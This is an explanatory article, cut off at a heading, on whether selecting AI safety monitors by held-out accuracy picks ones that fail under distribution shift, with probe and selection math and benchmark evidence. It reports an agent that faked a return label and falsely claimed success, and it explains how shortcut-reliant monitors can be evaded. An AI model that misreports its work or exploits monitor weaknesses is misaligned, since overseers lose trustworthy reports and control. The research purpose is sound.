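# Does choosing safety monitors by held-out accuracy favour fragile ones?

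## What is a safety monitor, and how is one chosen?

A safety monitor is a classifier (a program that sorts its inputs into categories) that reads an AI system's inputs, outputs or internal states and flags misuse or deception. Companies use monitors with large language models, the text-producing programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Users can sometimes get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse, and a model can misreport its own work. A flag may block a reply, pause the model, or send the conversation to a slower, more careful check.

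Developers usually train many monitors, which together form a candidate pool. The procedure for choosing one from the pool is called a selection rule. A common rule is to deploy the monitor that scores best on examples kept out of training. This rule's weakness is that these examples usually come from the same sources as the training data, while the conversations that a deployed monitor checks do not. Whether the rule therefore tends to pick monitors that do badly once the data change has to be tested by experiment.

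### Kinds of monitor

Anthropic runs a misuse monitor on its model Fable 5. Classifiers look for requests for restricted help with biology, and any request they flag goes to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the monitor blocked almost all biology questions at launch. The company then rewrote the rules that define restricted content, produced new training data from them and retrained the classifier, which cut diverted biology requests by about 85%.

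Deception is a different problem. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave everyday tasks to agents, which are language models that act through software tools. One task was to return a cabinet bought on Amazon and forward the email with the return label to a friend, but the label attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user so. Another wrote its own "return label" text file, gave it the original filename, emailed it, and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent got the higher score for completing the task. Its final message doesn't reveal the falsehood, so a monitor would have to read the earlier tool output to detect it.

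A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's activations, the numbers that the model computes at each of its layers as it processes text. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, built probes on a model with 80 layers, where each token (a word or piece of a word) becomes a list of 8,192 numbers at every layer. Their simplest design averages those lists over the whole conversation, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

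score = σ(θ · ā)

Here ā is the average activation, θ the learned weights and σ the squeezing function. Other designs use the highest-scoring token, or learn which tokens to weight most heavily. The monitored model computes its activations anyway, so running a probe takes almost no extra compute, about a millionth of what a medium-sized language model uses as a monitor. A probe can also read a different model from the one that acted. Zhang and colleagues replayed transcripts of other companies' agents through an open model and trained their probes on that model's activations.

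A guard model is a language model trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, and it reads only text. Alibaba trained Qwen3Guard on 1.19 million labelled prompts and responses, according to *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of reasoning models. Some guard models add a middle label, "controversial", and name the category of harm.

The remaining kind of monitor, a prompted model, needs no special training. A developer gives a general language model instructions and asks it for a verdict. McKenzie and colleagues showed such a model a conversation with two possible continuations, one calling it high-stakes and one low-stakes, and turned the model's relative probabilities for the two into a score. A prompted model can read any text its operator puts in the prompt. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of such monitors, gives them either the task and the resulting solution or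 the full record of the agent's steps.

Real deployments combine several of these monitors. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier that reads both sides of the conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists classifiers on activations, fast classifiers that recognise sensitive topics, and a "safety reasoner" that evaluates what they pass on. It also lists a separate monitor for misaligned behaviour, which reads the agent's chain of thought (its written-out reasoning) and its actions. Developers choose each layer from its own pool of candidates.

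### From labelled data to a chosen candidate

The work begins with labelled examples, which developers often have a language model both write and grade. McKenzie and colleagues wanted to detect "high-stakes" conversations, ones whose content suggests that significant harm could follow. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write examples and rate the stakes from 1 to 10, then discarded those rated 4 to 7 as ambiguous. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an open guard model, uses three groups of prompts: harmful ones, broadly harmless ones, and harmless ones that are close to a forbidden subject in topic or vocabulary and differ only in intent. The third group is meant to stop the guard from flagging a prompt just because it contains a particular word.

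Developers then split the data. They fit each monitor on a training set, compare monitors on a validation set, and ideally keep a test set for the final report. Held-out accuracy is a monitor's accuracy on examples that were not used for training but came from the same sources as the training data. Such examples are familiar data ("in-distribution" in the technical literature). Shifted data ("out-of-distribution") follow a different distribution, for example because they come from other sources or writers, or cover other topics.

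The monitors in a candidate pool may differ in the random seed that sets their starting weights, the layer a probe reads, architecture, regularization (a penalty that discourages extreme weights), training data or, for prompted models, the wording of the prompt. Three scores are in common use for comparing them.

Accuracy is the share of examples that a monitor labels correctly. It depends on a threshold, the score above which the monitor flags an example. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a monitor scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate is the share of harmful examples the monitor flags when the threshold is set so that it also flags a chosen share of harmless ones, such as 1%.

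These scores can rank monitors differently, even on the same data. McKenzie and colleagues' probes had a higher AUROC than a prompted 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but a lower detection rate at 1% false positives. The choice of metric is therefore part of the selection rule, and a change in ranking caused by switching metrics should not be mistaken for an effect of shifted data.

Their paper also shows how many separate selections go into one monitor, and on what evidence each rests.

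| What they chose | Options | Deciding score | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer for the probe | Layers of an 80-layer model | Accuracy in five-fold cross-validation | Familiar: synthetic training set |
| Probe architecture | Six designs | Mean AUROC | Shifted: development parts of outside datasets |
| Prompt wording | Four templates | Mean AUROC | Shifted: the same |
| Stopping point for fine-tuned models | Successive passes over the data | Validation loss | Familiar: synthetic validation set |

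Five-fold cross-validation trains on four fifths of the data and scores on the remaining fifth, rotating until each fifth has been used for scoring. Validation loss measures error on held-out examples and also penalises misplaced confidence. The team picked the layer and the stopping point on familiar data, and the architecture and prompt on shifted data. Saying that developers pick everything by held-out accuracy simplifies what careful ones do, but it accurately describes at least part of this pipeline.

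### Thresholds and rare events

Developers set the threshold last before deployment, usually to limit false alarms. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) set it so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges. The earlier *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) searched for the combination of thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping false alarms under fixed limits, such as an added 0.5% on multi-turn WildChat conversations.

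At thresholds this strict, a monitor with a high AUROC can still miss many of the cases it is meant to catch. One of Zhang and colleagues' probes, which targets explicit false claims, reached an AUROC of 0.979 on a test with only 37 deceptive runs. It caught 7 of them (18.9%) with false alarms on 1% of neutral turns, 21 (56.8%) at 2%, and all 37 at 5%. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-positive rate, and their best language-model monitor caught 55%.

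Strict thresholds are necessary because harmful requests are rare. Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and that a monitor catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are harmful and the monitor catches 90. Of the 99,900 harmless requests it flags 999. That makes 1,089 flags, of which 90 are right: about 8%. In general, with base rate π, detection rate D and false-positive rate F,

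precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

where precision is the share of flags that are correct. If 8% of requests were harmful, the rate that *PreAct-Bench* (2026) assumes in its tests of monitors that predict unethical actions, the same monitor would be right in 89% of its flags.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.879 for one detector of agents that an attacker has taken over. When 2% of runs contained attacks, the detector raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

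### Shortcuts, groups and shifts

A monitor can score well on familiar data by relying on a shortcut instead of a core feature. A core feature is a signal tied to the behaviour that the monitor should detect, such as a request for help with a crime. A shortcut is a signal that merely accompanies that behaviour in the training data. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites the standard example from medicine, in which image classifiers for pneumonia relied on metal tokens in chest X-rays from different hospitals instead of signs of the disease. The shortcut stops working when such a classifier is used at a new hospital.

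Monitors also learn shortcuts. McKenzie and colleagues gave one of their probes a message about someone who had collected a food delivery through emergency exit doors. The probe rated the message high-stakes, but no longer did so when they deleted the word "emergency". They had tried to prevent this by discarding training examples that a simple word-counting classifier could label from a few words, but some wording that correlated with the labels remained.

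Researchers can measure this kind of failure by dividing examples into groups that share a label and another attribute, such as source, topic, language or length. If the label is "high-stakes or not" and the attribute is "contains an alarming word or not", there are four groups, and the food-delivery message belongs to the group of low-stakes messages that contain an alarming word. If that group is small, a monitor can get every example in it wrong and barely lower its average accuracy. Some researchers select monitors by worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any group, because it shows this failure.

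A monitor's conditions change between training and deployment. Users bring up topics that were not in the training set. Inputs get longer, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) found this shift difficult for existing probe designs. People write in other languages and dialects; *SalamahBench* (2026) tests guard models on Arabic. Developers replace the monitored model every few months, which affects probes most because activation patterns differ from model to model. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model. Users also adapt, and Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. This last shift is probably the worst, since the people causing it are searching for whatever the monitor misses.

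### A drop is not a re-ranking

Scores nearly always fall on shifted data, but the size of the drop alone is a poor measure of a monitor's fragility, because a monitor that was already inaccurate has less room to fall. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) gives an example with two hypothetical classifiers. When the data change, one falls from 80% to 75% and the other from 90% to 76%. The second loses 14 points rather than 5, but it is still the better classifier on the new data. At the extreme, a monitor that flips a coin scores 50% on any balanced test, so its score never drops.

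The same paper also offers a measure called effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on shifted data minus the accuracy predicted from its score on familiar data, based on how other models perform. This corrects for differences in accuracy on familiar data, but it still does not identify which monitor to deploy. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) points out that a model can beat its predicted accuracy and still have low accuracy compared with its rivals.

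Monitors should therefore be compared for selection by their level of performance on shifted data. A monitor is fragile if it performs worse on that data than other candidates in the same pool, whatever its held-out score. A monitor that is fragile in one pool could thus be the best available in a weaker one.

Two questions follow, and they need separate answers. Do scores fall under shift? And does the ranking of the candidates change? Take three invented monitors and two invented shifts:

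| Monitor | Familiar data | Shift 1 | Shift 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 81% | 72% |
| B | 94% | 79% | 80% |
| C | 91% | 76% | 84% |

The average score falls by 15 points under either shift. Under shift 1 the ranking stays the same, so choosing A by its held-out score was right, and only better candidates could have improved the result. Under shift 2 the ranking reverses, and A is the worst of the three. The selection regret, which is the gap between the chosen monitor's score and the best candidate's score on the target data, is 12 points. Oracle selection, which uses labelled data from the target distribution, would have picked C.

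Accuracy can fall sharply without changing how models rank. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested image classifiers on newly collected versions of two standard test sets and found large drops in accuracy, though models with higher original scores tended to lose less. A lower base rate can likewise reduce precision without changing the ranking. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that detect false citations, finds that only 4% of GPT-5.1's flags are correct at a base rate of 2%. The order of the tools is the same at any base rate because it depends on each tool's detection rate and false-positive rate.

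That guarantee no longer holds if the kind of harmless traffic changes as well as the amount. The hijacking detector with the 12.2 false alerts flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7% of "hard negatives", the harmless runs chosen to be difficult. A rival with a smaller gap between those two rates could overtake it on harder traffic. Rankings can also change by chance when the test set is small. With 37 deceptive runs, catching one more raises the detection rate by 2.7 points, which is enough to swap two close candidates.

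## How could choosing the highest held-out score choose a fragile monitor?

A small mathematical model shows how the best monitor on familiar data can become the worst on shifted data. Suppose that half of all conversations are harmful (label y = +1) and half are harmless (y = −1), and that a monitor sees only two numbers for each. One is a core feature, such as how clearly the user asks for help with something dangerous. The other is a shortcut, such as how many alarming words the message contains. In the training data both numbers average 1.5y, so +1.5 for harmful conversations and −1.5 for harmless ones. Both vary around that average in a bell curve with variance 1, independently of each other. The monitor computes

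score = core + w × shortcut

and flags the conversation if the score is above zero. The weight w measures how much the monitor relies on the shortcut.

For a harmful conversation the score averages 1.5(1 + w). Its variance is 1 + w², because the variances of independent quantities add up. The monitor is right when the score lands above zero, and harmless conversations are the mirror image, so

familiar accuracy = Φ(1.5(1 + w) / √(1 + w²))

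where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

Suppose the data then change but the core feature does not. If alarming words become equally common in harmful and harmless conversations, the shortcut is pure noise and accuracy is Φ(1.5 / √(1 + w²)). The association could also reverse, for example because attackers learn to avoid alarming words while nurses and novelists keep using them. Accuracy is then Φ(1.5(1 − w) / √(1 + w²)).

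| Weight on shortcut | Familiar data | Shortcut uninformative | Shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0 | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| w = 0.5 | 97.8% | 91.0% | 74.9% |
| w = 1 | 98.3% | 85.6% | 50.0% |

A developer who chooses by held-out accuracy deploys the monitor with w = 1. On familiar data, it scores half a point higher than the monitor with w = 0.5, entirely because it relies more on the shortcut. It scores more than 5 points lower if the shortcut becomes uninformative, and 25 points lower if the shortcut reverses.

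No weight does better than w = 1 on familiar data. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) explains, using a similar two-feature model, that the best weights are proportional to the difference between the two classes' averages, so two equally strong signals should get equal weight. The shortcut carries real information about familiar data, so a monitor that ignores it makes avoidable mistakes there. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) likewise finds, in a linear analysis, that adding such a feature can reduce error on familiar data and increase it on shifted data.

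These figures are illustrative, since the value 1.5 is arbitrary and a real monitor combines thousands of features. The result also depends on the core feature alone misclassifying some examples that the shortcut can correct. In the artificial data of *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), the core feature is clear enough to classify every example, and the shortcut agrees with it only 90% of the time. A classifier that relied on the shortcut alone would score 90% on familiar data, lower than one that used the core feature. Held-out accuracy does expose a shortcut when the familiar data contain enough examples where the shortcut fails.

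### How large the shift must be

The ranking can change even if the shortcut only weakens. In the two-feature model, w = 1, which has the highest held-out score, remains the best of the three monitors as long as the shortcut keeps at least 72% of its original strength. Below 72%, w = 0.5 overtakes it, and below 41%, w = 1 comes last. This fits the theoretical result in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* that accuracy on familiar and shifted data stop rising together when a non-causal correlation reverses or its signal becomes weak enough relative to noise.

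The shift may also affect only some of the traffic. If the shortcut reverses in 2% of conversations and holds in the rest, w = 0.5 already matches w = 1 on average accuracy. If it reverses in 1%, w = 1 still has the best average (97.8%, against 97.6% for w = 0.5 and 93.3% for w = 0), although it does no better than a coin flip on the affected conversations. For a misuse monitor, that 1% could contain most of the attacks. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found such hidden reversals in widely used image and text benchmarks. On some subsets of the shifted test data, sometimes more than half of the total, models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse. They searched for subsets with that property, so their result shows that these subsets exist but not how often a deployed model would encounter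 one.

Monitors with equal held-out scores can also perform very differently when the shortcut changes. Monitors with w = 2 and w = 0.5 both score 97.8% on familiar data. If the shortcut becomes uninformative, the w = 2 monitor's score falls to 74.9% and the w = 0.5 monitor's to 91.0%. If the shortcut reverses, they score 25.1% and 74.9% respectively. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification, because the familiar data don't determine which of several equally accurate models is right. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, credit the idea to an earlier study by D'Amour and colleagues, in which models that differed only in random seed had similar accuracy on familiar data but widely varying accuracy on shifted data.

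### When the same monitor is best on both

So far the candidates have differed only in their reliance on the shortcut. In practice some monitors are also simply better at detecting harm. A probe may read a more informative layer, or a guard model may have learned from more varied examples. To include this, let the core feature, as a given monitor reads it, average a·y instead of 1.5y, so that a higher a means a better reading. Keep w at 0.5 for every candidate:

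| Reading of core feature | Familiar data | Shortcut uninformative | Shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1.0 | 94.1% | 81.4% | 58.8% |
| a = 1.5 | 97.8% | 91.0% | 74.9% |
| a = 2.0 | 99.3% | 96.3% | 86.8% |

Every monitor loses accuracy, and the weakest loses most, but the ranking is the same in all three columns. The monitor with the highest held-out score is now the best one even when the shortcut reverses. The data changed in the same way as before, and only the candidate pool is different.

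Most pools will vary in both respects. When w is small, the number inside Φ is roughly a + 1.5w on familiar data and a − 1.5w on data where the shortcut reverses. If a and w vary independently across the pool, the covariance of those two quantities is

Var(a) − 2.25 Var(w)

which is positive when the standard deviation of a is more than 1.5 times that of w. The higher held-out score then tends to go with the higher shifted accuracy, and below that ratio it tends to go with the lower. A pool that spans several sizes of language model probably varies mostly in a. A pool of regularization settings for a single probe may vary mostly in w, in which case the same selection rule could work for the first choice and backfire for the second.

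An experiment with satellite images shows that the pool can have this effect. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 image classifiers on data in which geographic region served as a shortcut to the label. With clean labels, models with higher familiar accuracy also had higher shifted accuracy. The researchers then corrupted labels with probability 0.5. Among models trained until they had memorised every corrupted label, higher familiar accuracy went with lower shifted accuracy. Among models that stopped short of memorising, because of early stopping, stronger regularization or smaller size, the relation was positive again, though weaker. Both sets of models had the same corrupted data and test images, so the reversal came from which models were in the pool. A careful developer would tolerate far less corruption than half the labels, and the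 experiment doesn't show that the milder errors of a language model that grades training examples would have the same effect.

Two theoretical models may explain why the relation is often positive. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* assigns each classifier a single skill level and each image a difficulty level. If the new images are harder, every score falls, but more skilled classifiers still score higher. This corresponds to a pool that varies only in a.

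*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) lets classifiers differ in any direction but assumes that the shift moves the centres of the two classes in a random direction. Each class is a bell-shaped cloud in a space with many dimensions, where a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given classifier's weights. The shift therefore puts no candidate at a particular disadvantage. When familiar accuracy is plotted against shifted accuracy on the scale of the number inside Φ, the classifiers fall close to a straight line. Their deviation from it shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions.

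The proof assumes that the direction of the shift is independent of the classifiers. According to the paper, the pattern can fail if an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction. People searching for gaps in a misuse monitor are roughly like that adversary. Ordinary changes in what users talk about are probably closer to a shift in a random direction.

### What selection from a pool gains or loses

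The correlation between held-out and shifted accuracy determines how much selection helps. Let ρ be that correlation across the candidate pool, and let σ be the standard deviation of the candidates' shifted accuracy. Let e(n) be the average value of the largest of n random draws from a standard bell curve. If the two accuracies are jointly normal, which means that the candidates form an elliptical cloud when plotted, and the candidates are independent draws from that cloud, then picking the best of n by held-out score gives

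expected shifted accuracy of the chosen monitor − pool mean = ρ · σ · e(n)

In an elliptical cloud, a candidate whose held-out score is k standard deviations above average has, on average, a shifted accuracy ρk standard deviations above average. For the top scorer, k averages e(n). *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020) states the general result and credits it to the statisticians David and Galambos.

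The values of e(n) grow slowly. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) lists the average gap between the largest and smallest of n draws, and e(n) is half of that: 0.56 for 2 draws, 1.54 for 10 and 2.51 for 100. With σ set at 5 percentage points for illustration, the chosen monitor differs from the pool's average by:

| Correlation ρ | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
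| 0.9 | +2.5 points | +6.9 | +11.3 |
| 0.5 | +1.4 | +3.8 | +6.3 |
| 0.1 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +1.3 |
| −0.5 | −1.4 | −3.8 | −6.3 |

Held-out selection can do better than choosing a monitor at random and still miss most of the possible improvement. The best monitor in the pool lies σ · e(n) above the average, so the expected selection regret is (1 − ρ) · σ · e(n). With 100 candidates and ρ = 0.1, a developer gains 1.3 points over a random choice but misses another 11.3 that the best monitor would have provided.

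Training more candidates does little to make up for a weak correlation. A rule with ρ = 0.5 gains more from choosing between 2 candidates than a rule with ρ = 0.1 gains from choosing among 100. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a similar calculation in *Predict the Reward, Not the World* for AI judges that choose which of several programs to keep. A judge that picks the better of two programs 61.5% of the time would need to choose from 907 candidates to match one that is right 79.4% of the time and chooses from 8. Under joint normality, those success rates correspond to correlations of about 0.35 and 0.80.

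The formula assumes that the correlation ρ is equally strong throughout the pool, which may not hold in real pools. A few failed training runs that score badly on all data raise ρ, while the plausible winners may show no correlation or a negative one. The correlation among the plausible winners is what matters for selection, but it is harder to estimate because there are fewer of them and their scores are closer together. The formula also assumes a bell curve, which accuracies near 100% don't follow.

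### Perverse rules, uninformative rules and the winner's curse

Choosing the highest held-out score systematically favours fragile monitors only if ρ is below zero. In that case, the top scorer does worse on shifted data, on average, than a monitor picked at random, and each additional candidate increases the expected loss. More held-out data from the same sources won't help, because it measures familiar accuracy more precisely, so the developer more confidently picks the monitor that relies most on the shortcut.

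If ρ is near zero, choosing the highest held-out score is like picking a monitor at random. The developer gets an average monitor in expectation, but could still get a bad one. With σ at 5 points, about one pick in six is more than 5 points below the pool's mean.

One common cause is saturation, in which every candidate scores about 99% on familiar data. On a test set of 2,000 examples, a monitor that scores 99.1% makes only two fewer errors than one that scores 99.0%. Many candidates tie or nearly tie, even if their accuracy on shifted data varies widely. Teney, Oh and colleagues describe an image benchmark whose creators found no correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data. The creators had tuned every method for accuracy on familiar data, and all the methods scored 98–99% on it. Those scores varied so little that a correlation of either sign would have been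 hard to detect.

Measurement noise makes saturation worse. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on N examples is √(p(1 − p)/N), which is about 0.3 points for 98% on 2,000 examples. The true familiar accuracies of the monitors with w = 0.5 and w = 1 differ by half a point. If a developer scored each on its own sample of 2,000, the order would come out wrong about one time in eight. In this case, the error would help, because it would select the less fragile monitor.

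More generally, noise in the scores shrinks ρ towards zero, whether ρ is positive or negative. It multiplies the correlation by the square root of the scores' reliability, which is the share of their variance that reflects real differences between candidates. Suppose the true accuracies of candidates near 99% have a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and each measured score has a standard error of 0.22 points. Reliability is then about 17%, so an underlying correlation of 0.5 shrinks to about 0.2.

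The winner's curse is a different problem, because it inflates the winner's score even when nothing about the data changes. The candidate with the highest score usually has both real merit and good luck on the test examples. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, note that the observed performance of a model picked as the best is biased upwards, which invalidates the usual error bars. If 100 monitors all have a true accuracy of 98%, with independent noise of 0.31 points in each score, the top scorer will show about 98 + 2.51 × 0.31 = 98.8%, though it is no better than the rest.

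Developers normally score all candidates on the same examples, which reduces the inflation because an unusually easy test set raises every score together without changing the ranking. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026) compared shared and separate test questions in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* by repeatedly resampling the questions. In one case they chose among eight set-ups of a language model on a difficult knowledge test, using 64 questions in total. The winning score exceeded the best set-up's true accuracy by 3.1 points when all eight answered the same 64 questions, and by 18.9 points when each answered its own 8.

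The effect on the choice itself was much smaller. With shared questions, the selected set-up was on average only 0.4 points worse than the best one. In a pool of eight classifiers that differed only in random seed, the selected one scored 0.8 points too high and was 0.3 points worse than the best. These shortfalls were measured on familiar data, so they don't show how the winner would do after a shift.

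Reusing the same examples for many rounds of selection adds to the inflation. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, keeping a rewrite whenever it scored better on a fixed set of examples. The final score was higher than accuracy on 600 separate examples by 13 to 20 points when the fixed set had 16 examples, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. A team that keeps adjusting a monitor against one validation set does something similar, though usually with more examples and fewer rounds.

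*Valuing Winners* (2026), which simulates the problem for randomized experiments, finds that the bias is largest when samples are small, measurements are noisy and candidates nearly tie. A saturated pool has near-ties by definition, so an uninformative rule and an inflated score often occur together. Scoring the chosen monitor once on fresh examples from the original sources removes the inflation. Without that second score, a developer who sees the winner in the pool of 100 fall from 98.8% to 98.0% after deployment might blame a change in the traffic, when the score would have fallen just as far on unchanged traffic. The second score can't reveal a perverse rule, though, because that requires labelled examples of the shifted data.

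## Does higher accuracy on familiar data predict higher accuracy on shifted data?

Across a broad pool of image classifiers, those that score higher on familiar data usually score higher on shifted data too. The relation is much weaker among models with nearly equal held-out scores, and on some datasets it reverses. Most of this evidence dates from 2020 to 2023 and concerns networks far smaller than current language models. In 2025 and 2026, researchers examined whether the datasets behind the positive results could have exposed a harmful shortcut.

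### The case for held-out selection

The best evidence for choosing by held-out accuracy comes from *Accuracy on the Line*, which tested more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to large neural networks. For each pair of datasets, the researchers trained the models on the same familiar data, scored them on held-out familiar examples and on shifted ones, and plotted one score against the other.

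They stretched both axes with the probit transform, the inverse of the function Φ from the previous section. It turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. A rise from 50% to 55% is 0.13 on this scale, while a rise from 90% to 95%, which halves the errors, is 0.36. The stretch matters because a straight line on ordinary axes would eventually rise above 100% accuracy.

On the stretched axes, the models' scores fell close to straight lines. The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in shifted scores that the line accounts for, so a perfect fit has an R² of 1.

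| Familiar data | Shifted data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photos in ten categories) | CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected version | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, photos from another source | 0.991 | 949 |
| ImageNet (a large photo collection) | ImageNet-V2, a newly collected version | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
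| Wildlife-camera photos, pretrained models | Cameras at new locations | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife-camera photos, models trained from scratch | Cameras at new locations | 0.536 | 63 |

Accuracy fell across the whole pool under these shifts, sometimes by a lot, but models with the same held-out score lost about the same amount. The ranking of the models mostly stayed the same.

The researchers also varied model size, regularization, the training algorithm, the length of training and the amount of training data. R² stayed at 0.99 each time on CIFAR-10.2 and was similarly stable on four other pairs, including the satellite images. So held-out selection didn't backfire on these datasets, even among models that differed in regularization. The previous section raised the concern that it might, because such models could differ mostly in how much they rely on shortcuts. However, newly collected versions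 of a test set are very mild shifts. The satellite test uses images from later years and scores the worst region, so it is a better stand-in for deployment.

An R² of 0.984 means a correlation of 0.99. By the selection formula in the previous section, a developer choosing from such a pool would give up almost nothing. But these pools run from poor classifiers to excellent ones, and a developer's real choice is among the excellent ones. Suppose that familiar scores on a shortlist vary only a fraction k as much as in the whole pool, while the scatter around the line stays the same. If ρ is the correlation in the whole pool, the correlation within the shortlist is

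kρ / √(k²ρ² + 1 − ρ²)

With k = 0.1, the correlation falls from 0.99 to 0.62 for the satellite images and from 0.94 to 0.26 for the pretrained wildlife models. Part of the scatter is measurement noise, so the true correlations would be somewhat higher. Still, a line that fits 162 models almost perfectly can predict poorly which of the top five is best.

### Equal on familiar data, unequal on shifted data

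Some datasets in *Accuracy on the Line* showed no linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data. In one, Camelyon17, models judge whether microscope images of breast-cancer tissue contain tumour. The shifted images come from a hospital that is missing from the training data and that stains and photographs its samples differently. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new one. Averaging each model's results over ten training runs didn't remove this spread, but strong data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) reduced it.

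Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, tested how common such cases are. They took networks pretrained on ImageNet, fine-tuned them on one dataset after another, and scored each on familiar and shifted data. Their plots fall into four patterns, each with a different consequence for selection:

| Pattern | Example | What held-out selection achieves |
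|---|---|---|
| Rising line | Clip art and sketches | Finds a model close to the best |
| Vertical line: similar high familiar scores, very different shifted scores | Sketches and photos | Little better than a random pick |
| Horizontal line: low shifted scores for every model | Infographics and quick drawings | Little, but no other rule would do much better |
| No clear trend | Wildlife cameras at two locations | Little |

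They didn't find that models with higher accuracy on familiar data tended to do worse after the shift. They concluded that practitioners who want robust models should concentrate on reducing error on familiar data.

The vertical line is the underspecification described in the previous section. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes it from a better-known failure, in which the most accurate model on familiar data has to use a shortcut. One example is a skin lesion classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had used to mark lesions they thought cancerous. The doctors' judgement could draw on information that wasn't in the photograph, so ignoring the ink would have lowered accuracy on familiar data. Every well-trained model should therefore have the same defect, whereas with underspecification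 only some of them do.

D'Amour and colleagues tested for underspecification by training the same system repeatedly, changing only something arbitrary such as the random seed, and then running stress tests. Some tests scored subgroups separately, some used shifted data, and others altered an input and checked whether the output changed when it shouldn't. If all the copies do equally badly, the data or the task is probably at fault. If copies with equal held-out accuracy perform differently on the stress tests, the system is underspecified. The team found such differences in every field they tried, including medical imaging, language processing and prediction from patient records.

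Held-out accuracy can't identify the better copy, and Teney and colleagues state in *Predicting is not Understanding* that it can't be used to choose models for shifted data without further assumptions. But the better copy is no less accurate on familiar data, so a developer with any other useful evidence can choose between the copies on that basis.

Neural networks that learn to carry out algorithms are an extreme case. In *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks*, Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues (2022) studied a benchmark of 30 classical algorithms, such as sorting and graph search. In its standard version, networks are trained on problems with 16 elements and tested on problems with 64. One task is to find the order of multiplying a chain of matrices that takes the fewest operations. Every model reached 99.5% on familiar problems, but on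 the larger ones some scored about 60% and others about 80%. Scores on the larger problems varied widely even among models that started from the same initial weights. On another task, all the architectures scored 100% on familiar data and between 69% and 88% on shifted data.

Using held-out accuracy to decide when to stop training had the same problem. One task was to find a network's bridges, the links whose removal would split it. During training, accuracy on larger networks rose from around 30% to above 90% after accuracy on familiar data had become almost perfect. A developer who stopped training when the held-out score levelled off would have missed most of that gain.

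A high score on one shifted test didn't guarantee a high score on another either. Mahdavi and colleagues later built a model that scored about 98% on this task for the benchmark's larger networks. They then tested it on 1,000 pairs of networks. Each network had two clusters and a link between them, which was a bridge in only one network of each pair. The model got 7 pairs right, while guessing would have got about 250. Most bridges in the benchmark were on chains that branched off a single cluster, so the model could score well without learning what a bridge is.

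Algorithmic tasks have exact answers and no noise, so perfect held-out scores are easier to reach than in misuse detection. The closest parallel to this in monitoring is a pool of monitors that all score near 100% on synthetic data from one source.

### When the higher score goes with the worse model

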